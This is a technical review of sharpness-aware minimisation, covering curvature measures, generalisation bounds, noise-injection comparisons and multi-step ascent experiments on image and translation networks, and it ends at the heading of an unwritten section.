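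Foret and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalues of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the top eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. The ratio of the largest to the fifth-largest eigenvalue was up to 11.4 without SAM and 2.6 with it. If these ratios also come from the end of training, the fifth eigenvalue fell only about fivefold, from 2.1 to 0.4. SAM would then have flattened the sharpest direction more than the others, and the trace may have fallen by much less than 24-fold.

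### Why the size of the groups matters

*Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Luo, Harandi and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAM when it computes a separate perturbation for each group of m examples. It models training with a stochastic differential equation, which replaces the discrete updates with a continuous path that has a steady drift and random jitter. The exact formulas apply to unnormalised SAM, whose ascent step is ρg instead of ρg/‖g‖.

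One step is enough to see where the main result comes from. For a group with loss f and gradient g, the gradient at w + ρg is approximately g + ρHg, where H is the Hessian of f. This is also the gradient of f + (ρ/2)‖g‖². Averaged over random groups, ‖g‖² equals the squared gradient of the full loss plus tr(V)/m, where V is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The drift therefore lowers

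L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m) tr(V)

The last term penalises differences between the gradients of individual examples. It is eight times as large at m = 32 as at m = 256, and it disappears if SAM computes the ascent step from the whole training set.

Disagreement between gradients can be related to curvature, although they are different quantities. Suppose the loss is squared error, defined as half the square of each example's error, and every error at a minimum has the same small size r. Each example's gradient is then r times the gradient of the network's output, and tr(V) is approximately r² times the trace of the Hessian. This fits Wen and colleagues' result that SAM with single examples reduces the trace. But in the unnormalised algorithm, the penalty shrinks as the errors shrink.

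Normalised SAM, the usual version, follows the same pattern according to Luo and colleagues, but has no closed formula. Normalised and unnormalised SAM can behave differently near a minimum. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) plots both on the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² used earlier. Unnormalised SAM stops at a nearby minimum, as gradient descent does, because its ascent step shrinks to zero with the gradient. Normalised SAM keeps moving along the line of minima towards the flattest point, a = b = 1.

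*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) reports that better generalisation does not require normalisation. That finding concerns accuracy with unperturbed weights. Resistance to weight changes depends more directly on moving towards flatter minima, so normalisation could matter more for it.

### Two bounds on the loss on new data

Theorems about generalisation give another kind of prediction. Foret and colleagues and Jacobson and colleagues both use PAC-Bayes theory, which deals with weights drawn at random from a distribution. It bounds their average loss on new data by their average training loss plus a penalty. The penalty measures how far the distribution lies from another one that the analyst fixed before seeing the data. Both papers draw the weights by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over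 the choice of training set,

E[L_new(w + ε)] ≤ E[L_train(w + ε)] + h(σ)

h(σ) = √( [ (k/4) log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + log(n/δ) + 2 log(6n + 3k) ] / (n − 1) )

where k is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. The penalty h falls as the noise grows, because noisier weights carry less information about the training set.

Under Foret and colleagues' assumption that noise does not lower the expected loss on new data, the clean loss is no higher than the left-hand side. To replace the average training loss with the maximum, they choose σ so small that the noise stays within a distance ρ with probability 1 − 1/√n:

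L_new(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_train(w + ε) + √( [ k log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + smaller terms ] / (n − 1) )

The required σ is ρ/(√k + √(log n)). For ResNet-18 with 50,000 images and a radius ρ of 0.05, that is 0.000015 per weight, far less than the noise on analogue chips. The final inequality also bounds only the loss with unperturbed weights, so it gives no guarantee about a network after noise or rounding.

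Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the bound does not explain SAM's better generalisation either. Replacing the average with a maximum only loosens it, and using a separate maximum for each small group loosens it further. If tighter bounds meant better generalisation, training with random noise should do best and SAM with groups of 128 should do worst. Of the weight-perturbation methods they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, only SAM with groups of 128 improved test accuracy substantially.

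Jacobson and colleagues keep the noise on the left-hand side, which makes their bound more relevant to weight perturbation. Their Theorem 4.1 allows the training noise to be larger than the test noise:

E[L_new(w + ε)] under σ_test ≤ E[L_train(w + ε)] under σ_train + h(σ_train), for σ_train > σ_test

The theorem assumes that both noise levels are small and that the loss on new data has a Hessian with a positive trace. The noise formula then applies, and the loss on new data rises with σ. The loss under the test noise is therefore lower than under the larger training noise, which the PAC-Bayes inequality already bounds. Jacobson and colleagues justify the positive-trace assumption by arguing that most eigenvalues should be positive at the end of training. However, the trace could still be negative if a few large negative eigenvalues outweighed many small positive ones.

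Larger training noise raises the noisy training loss but lowers h, so training with more noise than the test level can give a better bound. An example is a network with 100 weights of typical size 1, trained on 10,000 examples, with δ = 0.05 and test noise of 0.1. Raising the training noise from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers h from 0.122 to 0.108 and raises the noisy training loss by 0.015 times the trace, so the larger noise gives the better bound if the trace is below about 1. P and Q have traces of 100 and 200, so matching the test noise gives the better bound for both.

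The advantage comes from limited data. With unlimited data, h would vanish, and no other level of training noise could do better than the level expected in use. A tighter bound also does not prove a lower loss, since the true loss may lie anywhere below the bound.

Like Foret and colleagues' bound, this one guarantees nothing for a network of practical size. For ResNet-18 with 50,000 examples, h is about 6.2 when the noise is as large as a typical weight and 3.5 when it is twice as large. h drops below 1 only when the noise is more than seven times the size of a typical weight, which would leave little of the trained network intact. The theorem gives a reason to try training with more noise than the network will face at test time, but it doesn't specify how much more. Jacobson and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers.

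### SAM as a bound on the noise objective

In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (2022), Möllenhoff and Khan connect SAM with noise-injection training. They take the expected loss under Gaussian noise, reverse its sign and treat it as a function of the Gaussian's parameters. They compute this function's Fenchel biconjugate, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. The result contains a maximum over weight changes, like the one in SAM's objective. Reversing the sign again turns this lower bound into the tightest upper bound on the expected loss that a convex function can give in this way, with SAM's maximum in place of the average over noise.

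A simpler argument shows how loose a bound such a replacement can give. For a number a, let M be the largest value of L(w + ε) − a‖ε‖² over all changes ε. Then L(w + ε) is at most M + a‖ε‖² for every ε, so the average loss under noise is at most M + aσ²d. For a quadratic loss at a minimum, the best choice of a is λmax/2, which bounds the average rise by σ²dλmax/2. This is the noise formula with every eigenvalue replaced by the largest.

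With σ = 0.1, the bound for Q is 1.0, which equals the true average. The bound for P is 50, a hundred times the true average of 0.5. A worst-case objective is therefore a good substitute for the noise objective when curvature is spread evenly, but a poor one when a few directions dominate. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that curvature in trained image classifiers is spread very unevenly.

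### Rescaled weights

Dinh and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling can sharpen a minimum without changing the network's output, and their objection applies to all three formulas. A ReLU, a common type of unit, passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's output the same, but makes the curvature along the outgoing weights a hundred times as large.

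Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures the change in each weight relative to its size. In effect, it multiplies each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the ordinary trace is about fifty times larger at a = 10, b = 0.1 than at a = b = 1, but the rescaled trace is 4 at both points.

The right measure depends on how the weights physically change, as in the earlier example of that network. The ordinary trace suits noise of fixed size, and the rescaled trace suits noise proportional to each weight.

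Rounding can raise the loss or leave it unchanged, depending on whether weights share a step. With a = 10, b = 0.1 and one 4-bit step for both weights, the step is about 1.43, so the smaller weight rounds to zero and the loss rises from 0 to 1. If each weight has its own step, rounding changes neither. For a network with a separate step for each group of weights, the rounding formula becomes a sum over the groups, each with its own S² and share of the trace.

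Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that, even with rescaling, classification losses remain sensitive to the overall scale of the weights. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes every prediction more confident but changes none of the predicted classes. On examples that the network already classifies correctly, the loss and its curvature may shrink almost to zero, but noise proportional to the weights would still flip the same predictions. Lower curvature therefore does not necessarily mean that noise will reduce accuracy less.

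### Where the quadratic approximation fails

Every formula so far assumes the loss is quadratic, and Watts and colleagues stress that low curvature guarantees nothing outside the region where that holds. This region shrinks as a network gets deeper. Consider a chain of ten weights, all equal to 1, that multiply together, with a loss equal to (product − 1)². The noise formula predicts an average rise of 10σ², while the exact answer is (1 + σ²)¹⁰ − 1. At σ = 0.1 the formula gives 0.100 and the exact answer is 0.105. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives 2.5 and the exact answer is 8.3, because errors in different layers multiply.

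For large weight changes, the mathematics can overestimate the drop in accuracy. The predicted drop grows without limit, but accuracy cannot fall below zero and usually levels off near chance. If 8-bit rounding lowers accuracy by one percentage point, the predicted drop for 4-bit rounding is 289 points, which is impossible.

The assumption of a zero gradient is also doubtful, particularly for networks trained with SAM. Si and Yun prove that normalised SAM with a constant radius ρ may never converge to a minimum. For smooth non-convex losses and full batches, their guarantee allows the average squared length of the gradient to stay as high as β²ρ², where β is an upper limit on the curvature. If the gradient has length βρ, an adversary who can move the weights by the same distance ρ could gain as much as βρ² from the slope alone, twice the most that curvature could contribute. Even an exact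 minimum of the training loss is generally not a minimum of the loss on new data, so an adversary can exploit a slope there too.

Fine-tuning fits neither the average nor the worst-case formula, because its effect depends on the direction of the update. Watts and colleagues predict forgetting as half the squared length of the update times the curvature along it. For an update of length 1, this gives 1.0 for Q in every direction, but anything from 0 to 50 for P. Even when the trace and the largest eigenvalue are known, the result for P depends on the new task, which the people pretraining a language model usually do not know in advance.

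## Experiments on accuracy with unperturbed weights

SAM usually makes image classifiers more accurate even when nothing disturbs their weights. Many researchers attribute this gain to flatness, though the evidence for that explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the gain. If they are right, the higher accuracy would itself suggest that a network can withstand small weight changes.

### The first comparisons with SGD

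Foret and colleagues compared SAM with SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using fifteen combinations of network, training length and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) on each dataset. SAM had the lower test error in all thirty comparisons. With the strongest augmentation and the longest training, a WideResNet misclassified 2.2% of CIFAR-10 test images when trained with SGD and 1.6% when trained with SAM. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 16.1% and 12.8%.

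SAM's accuracy gain was sometimes smaller when other methods already limited overfitting. For PyramidNet, another convolutional network, SAM cut the CIFAR-100 error from 19.7% to 14.6% with simple augmentation. With stronger augmentation and ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs layers during training, SAM cut the error only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

Foret and colleagues also trained three ResNets on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. A pass through the data, or epoch, costs about twice as much with SAM, so the fairest comparison gives standard training twice as many epochs. Their test errors, in per cent, allow that comparison at two budgets:

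| Network | Standard, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Standard, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 19.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3 | 19.2 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

ResNet-50 did slightly worse with SAM at the smaller budget. SAM did better in the other five comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The widest margin is partly due to overfitting in the standard run, since ResNet-101's error without SAM rose by 1.4 points between 200 and 400 epochs. SAM's lead on ResNet-101 was 1.5 points at 200 epochs, when the standard run had its lower error.

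SAM also helped networks that were already very accurate. Brock, De and colleagues (2021) used it in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* to raise their best ImageNet accuracy without extra training data from 86.0% to 86.5%. When Foret and colleagues fine-tuned two large pretrained classifiers on nine datasets, SAM lowered the error every time, though often by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

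SAM improved accuracy most when some of the training labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed some of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a small ResNet and tested it on correctly labelled images. With 20% of the labels changed, accuracy was 84.8% after SGD and 95.1% after SAM. With 80% changed, it was 26.2% after SGD and 77.9% after SAM. Mixup, an established method that trains on blends of pairs of images, reached 93.0% with 20% changed and 70.2% with 80% changed. A network has to memorise an example to fit a random label, so SAM seems to discourage memorisation.

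### SAM and noise-injection training

Noise injection costs half as much as SAM, so it would be the better choice if it gave the same accuracy. Li and colleagues trained four networks with each method, after searching for a good radius and noise level. They used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, in place of SGD for the vision transformer ViT-S. Test accuracies are in per cent:

| Network | CIFAR-10: ordinary | SAM | Noise | CIFAR-100: ordinary | SAM | Noise |
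|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.96 | 95.43 | 94.97 | 75.43 | 76.74 | 76.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.10 | 96.56 | 96.01 | 78.10 | 80.48 | 80.21 |
| WideResNet | 96.85 | 97.35 | 96.73 | 82.51 | 84.68 | 83.67 |
| ViT-S | 86.60 | 87.48 | 86.53 | 63.66 | 64.83 | 63.67 |

On CIFAR-100, noise produced most of SAM's accuracy gain in the two smaller convolutional networks and about half of it in the WideResNet, but it did not improve the transformer's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, noise produced no worthwhile gain in any network.

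Li and colleagues' mixture of noisy and ordinary gradients did better, reaching 81.18% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and beating SAM on ImageNet with all four networks tested. With ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy was 76.62% for SGD, 77.15% for SAM and 77.82% for the mixture. The mixture uses two batches per step, so it uses twice as much data as SAM in the same number of steps. The extra data made little difference on CIFAR-100, since a refined version of the mixture lost only 0.24 points when both gradients came from one batch. It could make more difference on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues consider networks typically under-trained.

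Jacobson and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for noise with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The following clean accuracies are averages over three trained networks:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SGD | 79.31 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.15 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 78.34 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34 |
| Noise, σ = 0.03 | 78.96 |
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.69 |
| Noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.05 |

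Noise injection gave lower accuracy than SGD at every noise level they tested, but at the lowest levels the difference was under half a point, not much more than the variation between training runs. They tested no radius between 0 and 0.2, so the best radius for clean accuracy may be smaller than 0.2. They also used the test images to choose which epoch's weights to keep, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

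The collapse at ρ = 0.8 looks like an optimisation failure. Jacobson and colleagues found that large radii led SAM into flat regions early in training, where the gradients were so small that the weights barely moved any further and the loss never became low. The same limit appears in the later experiments on noisy weights.

The values of σ in the two studies are not comparable, because Li and colleagues scale their noise by the length of each filter's weight vector and Jacobson and colleagues scale theirs by the largest weight. For a filter with 576 weights, that length is 24 times the size of a typical weight, so Li and colleagues' σ = 0.01 disturbs each weight by about a quarter of the typical size. Li and colleagues also increase the noise gradually during training, whereas Jacobson and colleagues keep it constant in the runs above. Either difference could explain why only one of the studies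 found a benefit on CIFAR-100.

### Replaying SAM's perturbations at random

In *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) examined which properties of SAM's ascent step produce the gain. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.09 and recorded the ascent step ε for every batch. For each window of ten consecutive batches, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of each weight's perturbation. They then trained a separate network with SGD. At each step they drew a random perturbation from a scaled version of these statistics and used it in place of SAM's ascent step.

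A replayed perturbation preserves how much SAM typically moves each weight at that stage of training, but not the exact direction of the ascent step or any connection with the current batch. Replay recovered little of SAM's gain over SGD. Over the last 50 of 250 epochs, average validation accuracy was 78.1% with SGD, 78.4% to 78.6% with replay and 80.5% with SAM. Only the SAM runs used weight decay, but adding the same weight decay to SGD lowered its accuracy to 76.7%.

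Another test changed only the direction of SAM's ε, making it random while keeping its length at 0.09. Accuracy was 76.5%, about the same as SGD with the same weight decay. So the gain does not come merely from computing the gradient at a distance ρ from the current weights.

Replay did much better when Han and colleagues mixed Gaussian noise into the perturbations, but the noise appears to have done nearly all the work. The replayed part was at most about 0.16 long. Noise of 0.05 per weight has a length of about 165 in a network with eleven million weights, a thousand times as much. Sorting the runs without weight decay by their noise level makes the point clearer:

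| Noise per weight | Replay included | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Yes | 99.4 | 79.8 |
| 0.06 | Yes | 98.7 | 79.8 |
| 0.0625 | No | 98.5 | 79.5 |
| 0.07 | Yes | 96.9 | 80.1 |
| 0.075 | No | 95.7 | 80.1 |
| 0.0875 | No | 89.8 | 79.6 |

Training accuracy falls steadily as the noise grows, whether or not the perturbation includes SAM's statistics.

Han and colleagues found that shuffling the recorded statistics in time lowered the accuracy of mixed replay by 0.1 to 0.8 points. They take this as a sign that the timing of the statistics matters, but selection could also explain at least part of the drop. They chose these settings from 375 candidates partly because the unshuffled version had done well in a trial run, and they included that run's random seed in the final averages. Some drop would therefore be likely after any change.

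### Noise strength and weight decay

Weight decay made the noise far more effective. With a coefficient of 0.0002 and noise of 0.0625 per weight, the best validation accuracy at any epoch was 82.0%. SAM's best was 81.0%, and SGD's was 79.5% at the best of three weight-decay settings. Each figure is an average over three runs.

Weight decay probably helps by stopping the weights from growing so large that the noise has little effect. ResNets contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. The network can therefore enlarge most of its weights without changing what it computes, which makes noise of a fixed size matter less. When the noise scales with the weights, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, enlarging them doesn't reduce its effect, even without weight decay.

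The noise-trained network and the SAM network reached similar validation accuracy, but by the end of training the SAM network classified almost 100% of the training images correctly, while the noise-trained network classified only 88.3% correctly. Strong noise apparently improves generalisation by preventing a close fit to the training set, whereas SAM improves it despite a nearly perfect fit.

The one-point lead of noise over SAM is weak evidence that noise is better. Han and colleagues searched 60 noise settings and then three levels of weight decay, but report only one setting for SAM. Their networks also reached only about 80% accuracy, compared with 96% for Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 on the same dataset, because they used no data augmentation and kept a first stage designed for much larger images. Noise may have substituted for the missing augmentation. Li and colleagues used augmentation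 and found no benefit from noise on CIFAR-10.

Even so, the study explains how some tests of random noise can fail. A random direction of length 0.09 changes each weight by about 0.00003, while the noise that worked was more than 2,000 times as strong. Tests that give noise the same length as SAM's ascent step show that direction matters at that length, but not that random noise is useless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that random perturbations helped little likewise applies only to the noise levels and training recipes they tried.

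### Ascent on a different batch

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with SAM's two gradients taken from different batches, to test whether they need to come from the same one. Accuracy fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, which removed nearly all of SAM's gain over SGD (78.10%). They conclude that a perturbation computed on one batch is little more than noise for another.

The formula from Luo and colleagues' analysis gives a more exact account. Take unnormalised SAM, and let the ascent step come from batch A and the update gradient from batch B. The update gradient is then approximately

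g_B + ρ H_B g_A

where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on batch B. Because the batches are independent, the second term averages to ρH∇L, with H and ∇L taken over the whole training set. This is the gradient of (ρ/2)‖∇L‖², so the drift lowers

L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖²

Ordinary SAM also penalises disagreement between examples, by (ρ/2m) tr(V), but only because it computes both gradients on the same examples. Computing them on different batches removes this penalty and keeps the one on the full gradient. If normalised SAM behaves similarly, Li and colleagues' result implies that most of the accuracy gain came from reducing disagreement between examples.

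This account fits several other findings. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups of examples, which enlarge the disagreement term, tended to improve accuracy. Statistical replay, which breaks the link between perturbation and batch, recovered little of the gain. Reducing disagreement should also discourage a network from memorising wrong labels, because a wrongly labelled image often pulls the weights in a different direction from the other images. But the different-batch experiment covers a single network and dataset, and the best radius may change when the batches differ.

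### Whether flatness causes the gain

SAM networks often have both higher accuracy and lower worst-direction curvature than SGD networks. Foret and colleagues measured a much smaller top eigenvalue after SAM, and Li and colleagues also found a smaller one. SAM could produce the flatness and the higher accuracy separately, so these results do not establish that the flatness causes the accuracy.

Flatness in random directions is unlikely to explain SAM's higher accuracy with unperturbed weights. In Li and colleagues' plots, the loss surface looked flatter around noise-trained networks than around SAM networks, yet the noise-trained networks had much larger top eigenvalues and generalised worse. In Jacobson and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 had a flatter-looking training minimum than any of the SAM networks they plotted, but its clean accuracy was about 2.5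 points lower than SAM's at ρ = 0.2. Under their strongest test noise, SAM and SGD networks also had almost the same average-direction sharpness on the training data throughout training.

Han and colleagues tried to reproduce SAM's accuracy gain by penalising curvature directly. They added either the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the last layer's Hessian to the training loss, multiplied by the squared length of that layer's weights so that rescaling the weights could not reduce the penalty. The best version reached 78.6% accuracy over the last 50 epochs, against 78.1% for SGD and 80.5% for SAM. This is a weak test of the flatness explanation, because the last layer holds only about 5,000 of the network's eleven million weights, and Han and colleagues did not search widely for the best penalty strength.

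Surveys of many trained networks have given conflicting results on whether sharpness predicts generalisation. Foret and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues in which a sharpness measure had the highest correlation with generalisation out of 40 measures. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues as evidence that the sharpness of the final network does not consistently predict generalisation in practical settings. They also cite Wen, Li and Ma, who argued in the same year that algorithms that reduce sharpness can generalise well for reasons beyond that reduction.

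A linear model with two weights shows that a flat minimum can generalise badly. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², so every pair of weights that adds up to 2 is a minimum, and the Hessian is the same at all of them. If the true rule is x₁ + x₂, the weights (1, 1) are correct for every input. The minimum at (11, −9) is exactly as flat, but for the input (1, 0) the model predicts 11 when the answer is 1.

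This measure of curvature ignores the size of the weights. The rescaled trace used in ASAM accounts for it, and is lower for the correct solution, at 4 for (1, 1) and 404 for (11, −9). But if the true rule were 11x₁ − 9x₂, the wrong solution would have the lower trace. Whether flatness helps therefore depends on the data as well as on how one measures flatness.

Foret and colleagues' results suggest another reply, that researchers should measure sharpness on small groups of examples. Across two public collections of trained networks, m-sharpness, which is sharpness measured on groups of m examples, predicted the gap between training and test performance better as m decreased. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the different-batch experiment, where the gain depended on perturbations fitted to particular examples. It also weakens the case for inferring robustness from accuracy,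 because chip noise and rounding are not fitted to particular examples.

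## Experiments with multi-step ascent and bounded worst-case changes

SAM's single ascent step is a rough search for the most harmful weight change. Researchers have tried using more steps in training to improve on one-step SAM, and in testing to measure how much damage a bounded weight change can do to a finished network. The extra steps have barely affected accuracy with unperturbed weights when used in training, but they matter far more in testing because a one-step search can greatly underestimate the damage.

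### Projected gradient ascent

The usual longer search is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start with ε = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at w + ε.
3. Move ε a fixed distance along that gradient.
4. If ε is now longer than ρ, shrink it to length ρ. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until k ascent steps are complete.

After the ascent steps, multi-step SAM computes one more gradient at w + ε and uses it to update w. With five ascent steps, each update needs six gradients, three times as many as ordinary SAM.

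Extra steps help where the gradient at w does not point along the steepest curvature. In the earlier bowl, L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²), the gradient at weights (0.01, 0.1) is (0.1, 0.1). This is halfway between the steep and shallow directions, but the most harmful change within a radius of 0.1 lies almost entirely along w₁. With steps of length 0.1, one step raises the loss by 0.042, two by 0.053 and three by 0.058. The largest possible rise within the radius is 0.061.

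The length of each step also matters. Some studies divide the radius into k steps of length ρ/k. In the bowl, two steps of 0.05 raise the loss by only 0.049, partly because the path bends and ends 0.097 from the start instead of 0.1. Such studies therefore change the final distance from the start as well as the number of steps.

### Accuracy after training with more steps

Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet with one, two, three and five ascent steps, twenty times each. Their appendix on this experiment does not give the step length. For most of training, one step produced a weight change nearly as harmful as several steps did. Near convergence on CIFAR-10, five steps reached a maximum loss about 3% higher on each batch than one step did. The "loss" here is the batch's error rate, so the 3% may mean percentage points.

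Two later studies divided the radius equally among the steps. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, kept the total at 0.05. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used the best radius for one-step SAM. Test accuracies are in per cent:

| Study | Network and data | Step length | One step | Most steps tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Not given | 97.23 | 97.23 (five) |
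| Foret and colleagues | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Not given | 83.28 | 83.40 (five) |
| Tiwary and Aananth | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ρ/k | 97.3 | 97.4 (five) |
| Chen and Zhou | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ρ/k | 80.93 | 80.65 (four) |

The CIFAR-100 gain in Foret and colleagues' runs is statistically significant but tiny, given that it took three times the computation. The fall in Chen and Zhou's runs is about as large as the variation between their four-step runs.

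Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared ten ascent steps with one, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. In their discussion, they give the total radius but not the length of each step. Ten steps did not improve accuracy, but the best radius on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.1 to 0.05. A better search finds a more harmful weight change within the same radius, so a radius that suits one step can be too large for ten. Studies that tune the radius for one step and keep it when adding steps may therefore underrate multi-step training.

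It is hard to tell whether the extra ascent steps produce flatter networks. In Foret and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, sharpness at the end of training was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five. But they measured each network's sharpness with the number of steps used to train it, so the test was stronger for the five-step networks.

Tiwary and Aananth removed this difference by measuring every network with one step. The rise in loss was 0.0048 for networks trained with one step and between 0.0081 and 0.0096 for those trained with two, three or five. They conclude that one-step training finds flatter solutions. The evidence is weak, since each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.003. Measuring with one step also favours one-step training, which directly reduces the rise after one step. Measuring with more steps could rank the networks differently.

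Their explanation is that one full-length step always ends at distance ρ, whereas a bent path may end closer. To test this, they trained with a random step of length 0.05 and reached 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.5% for SGD and 97.3% for SAM. They took the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues' paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. Han and colleagues, who ran all the comparisons themselves, found no gain from a random step of SAM's length.

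Another way to use several ascent steps is to minimise the average loss along the path. In *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) average the loss at w and at each of K ascent points. They usually make each step 1.5/K times the radius and project back when the path exceeds the radius. On German–English translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.69 with one step, 35.88 with two and 35.81 with three. The paper also reports 35.83 for one step at the same radius, so the advantage of two steps may be only 0.05.

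### Why the last gradient can point the wrong way

Chen and Zhou suggest that the problem comes from using a gradient computed at w + ε to update w. They argue that this works when the gradient, applied at w, points roughly towards the highest loss nearby, so that the update moves directly away from it.

The bowl shows why one step can achieve this. The first gradient is at 45 degrees to the steep direction, the gradient after one full-length step is at 12 degrees, and the worst point is at 6 degrees. The second gradient is therefore much closer to the direction of the worst point than the first. More steps would help further in this bowl, but in a real network the curvature changes along the path. After several turns, the last gradient may point towards high loss from where the search ended, while the same direction from w leads to a fairly flat region.

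Chen and Zhou's correction, XSAM, searches the plane defined by the last gradient and the direction from w to the end of the ascent path. It measures the loss at a fixed distance from w along 20 to 40 directions in this plane, then moves the weights away from the point with the highest loss. XSAM repeats the search once per epoch and keeps the same relative angle in between, so it adds little training time. In the one-step version, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours instead of 2.40.

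| Ascent steps | SAM | XSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.93 | 81.27 |
| 2 | 80.91 | 81.44 |
| 4 | 80.65 | 81.37 |

The correction adds 0.3 to 0.7 points, but taking two or four ascent steps instead of one improves XSAM's result by less than 0.2 points. Summing the gradients from all the ascent points reached 81.18% with two steps and 81.01% with four, so the search is not needed for much of the benefit.

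The drift would also disappear if the search were exact. At the worst point on the boundary, the gradient points straight outwards, so the last gradient has the same direction as the line from w to that point. In the bowl, both are at 6 degrees. Danskin's theorem then justifies applying that gradient at w. The drift therefore comes from stopping the search early, and dividing a fixed radius into shorter steps does not ensure that the search gets near the worst point.

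### The shape of the limit

How much damage an adversary can do also depends on how the limit measures the size of a change. Suppose a layer has four weights in a 2 × 2 matrix, and the gradient is 3 for the two weights on the diagonal and 1 for the other two. With each limit set to 0.1, the straight-slope approximation gives these worst cases:

| Limit | Most harmful change | Euclidean length | Predicted rise in loss |
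|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean: total length at most 0.1 | 0.067 on the diagonal, 0.022 elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Per-weight: each weight moves at most 0.1 | 0.1 on all four weights | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Sparse: one weight moves, by at most 0.1 | 0.1 on one diagonal weight | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Spectral norm at most 0.1 | 0.1 on the diagonal, zero elsewhere | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The spectral norm of a change to the weights is the most it can shift the layer's output for an input of length 1. The per-weight change in the table has a spectral norm of 0.2, which exceeds the spectral limit.

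Each limit suits a different threat. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a rounding step, so a per-weight limit fits it. Tampering with a few memory cells changes only a few weights, so a limit on the number of changed weights fits better. A spectral limit is useful for bounding how far a layer's output can move. SAM normally uses the Euclidean limit, which does not correspond exactly to any of these.

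The gap between per-weight and Euclidean limits grows with the number of weights. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-101, which has about 42 million weights, on CIFAR-10. A per-weight limit of 0.00002 allows a total change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.13, but their search within it lowered accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.7%. Their search within a Euclidean limit of 0.1 lowered accuracy to 55.1%, because the change, though shorter, could concentrate on the most sensitive weights.

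Researchers have mostly compared limits on weight perturbations by their effect on ordinary performance. Foret and colleagues found that a Euclidean limit gave a WideResNet higher CIFAR-10 accuracy than a per-weight limit. In Zhang and colleagues' multi-step method, the Euclidean limit worked better for ResNet-101, while the per-weight limit worked better for translation models (35.88 against 35.41 BLEU on German–English).

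Geetika and colleagues describe a spectral version of SAM, developed by Zhong and colleagues, for networks trained with Muon. It orthogonalises the gradient to obtain ε and limits the perturbation separately in each layer. In Geetika and colleagues' synthetic problems, spectral perturbations did better than Euclidean ones. None of these comparisons shows which limit best protects against a particular change to the weights.

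Sparse perturbations can also reduce the computation needed for training. In *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger*, Mi, Shen and colleagues (2022) compute SAM's usual ε and then set part of it to zero. One version perturbs only the weights with the largest squared gradients. Another periodically stops perturbing weights with small gradients and perturbs randomly chosen ones instead. They report that perturbing only half the weights preserves or improves accuracy. However, this does not train the network against sparse tampering, because half the weights still move by a tiny amount each, whereas an attacker might change a hundred weights by a lot.

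### Accuracy under bounded worst-case changes

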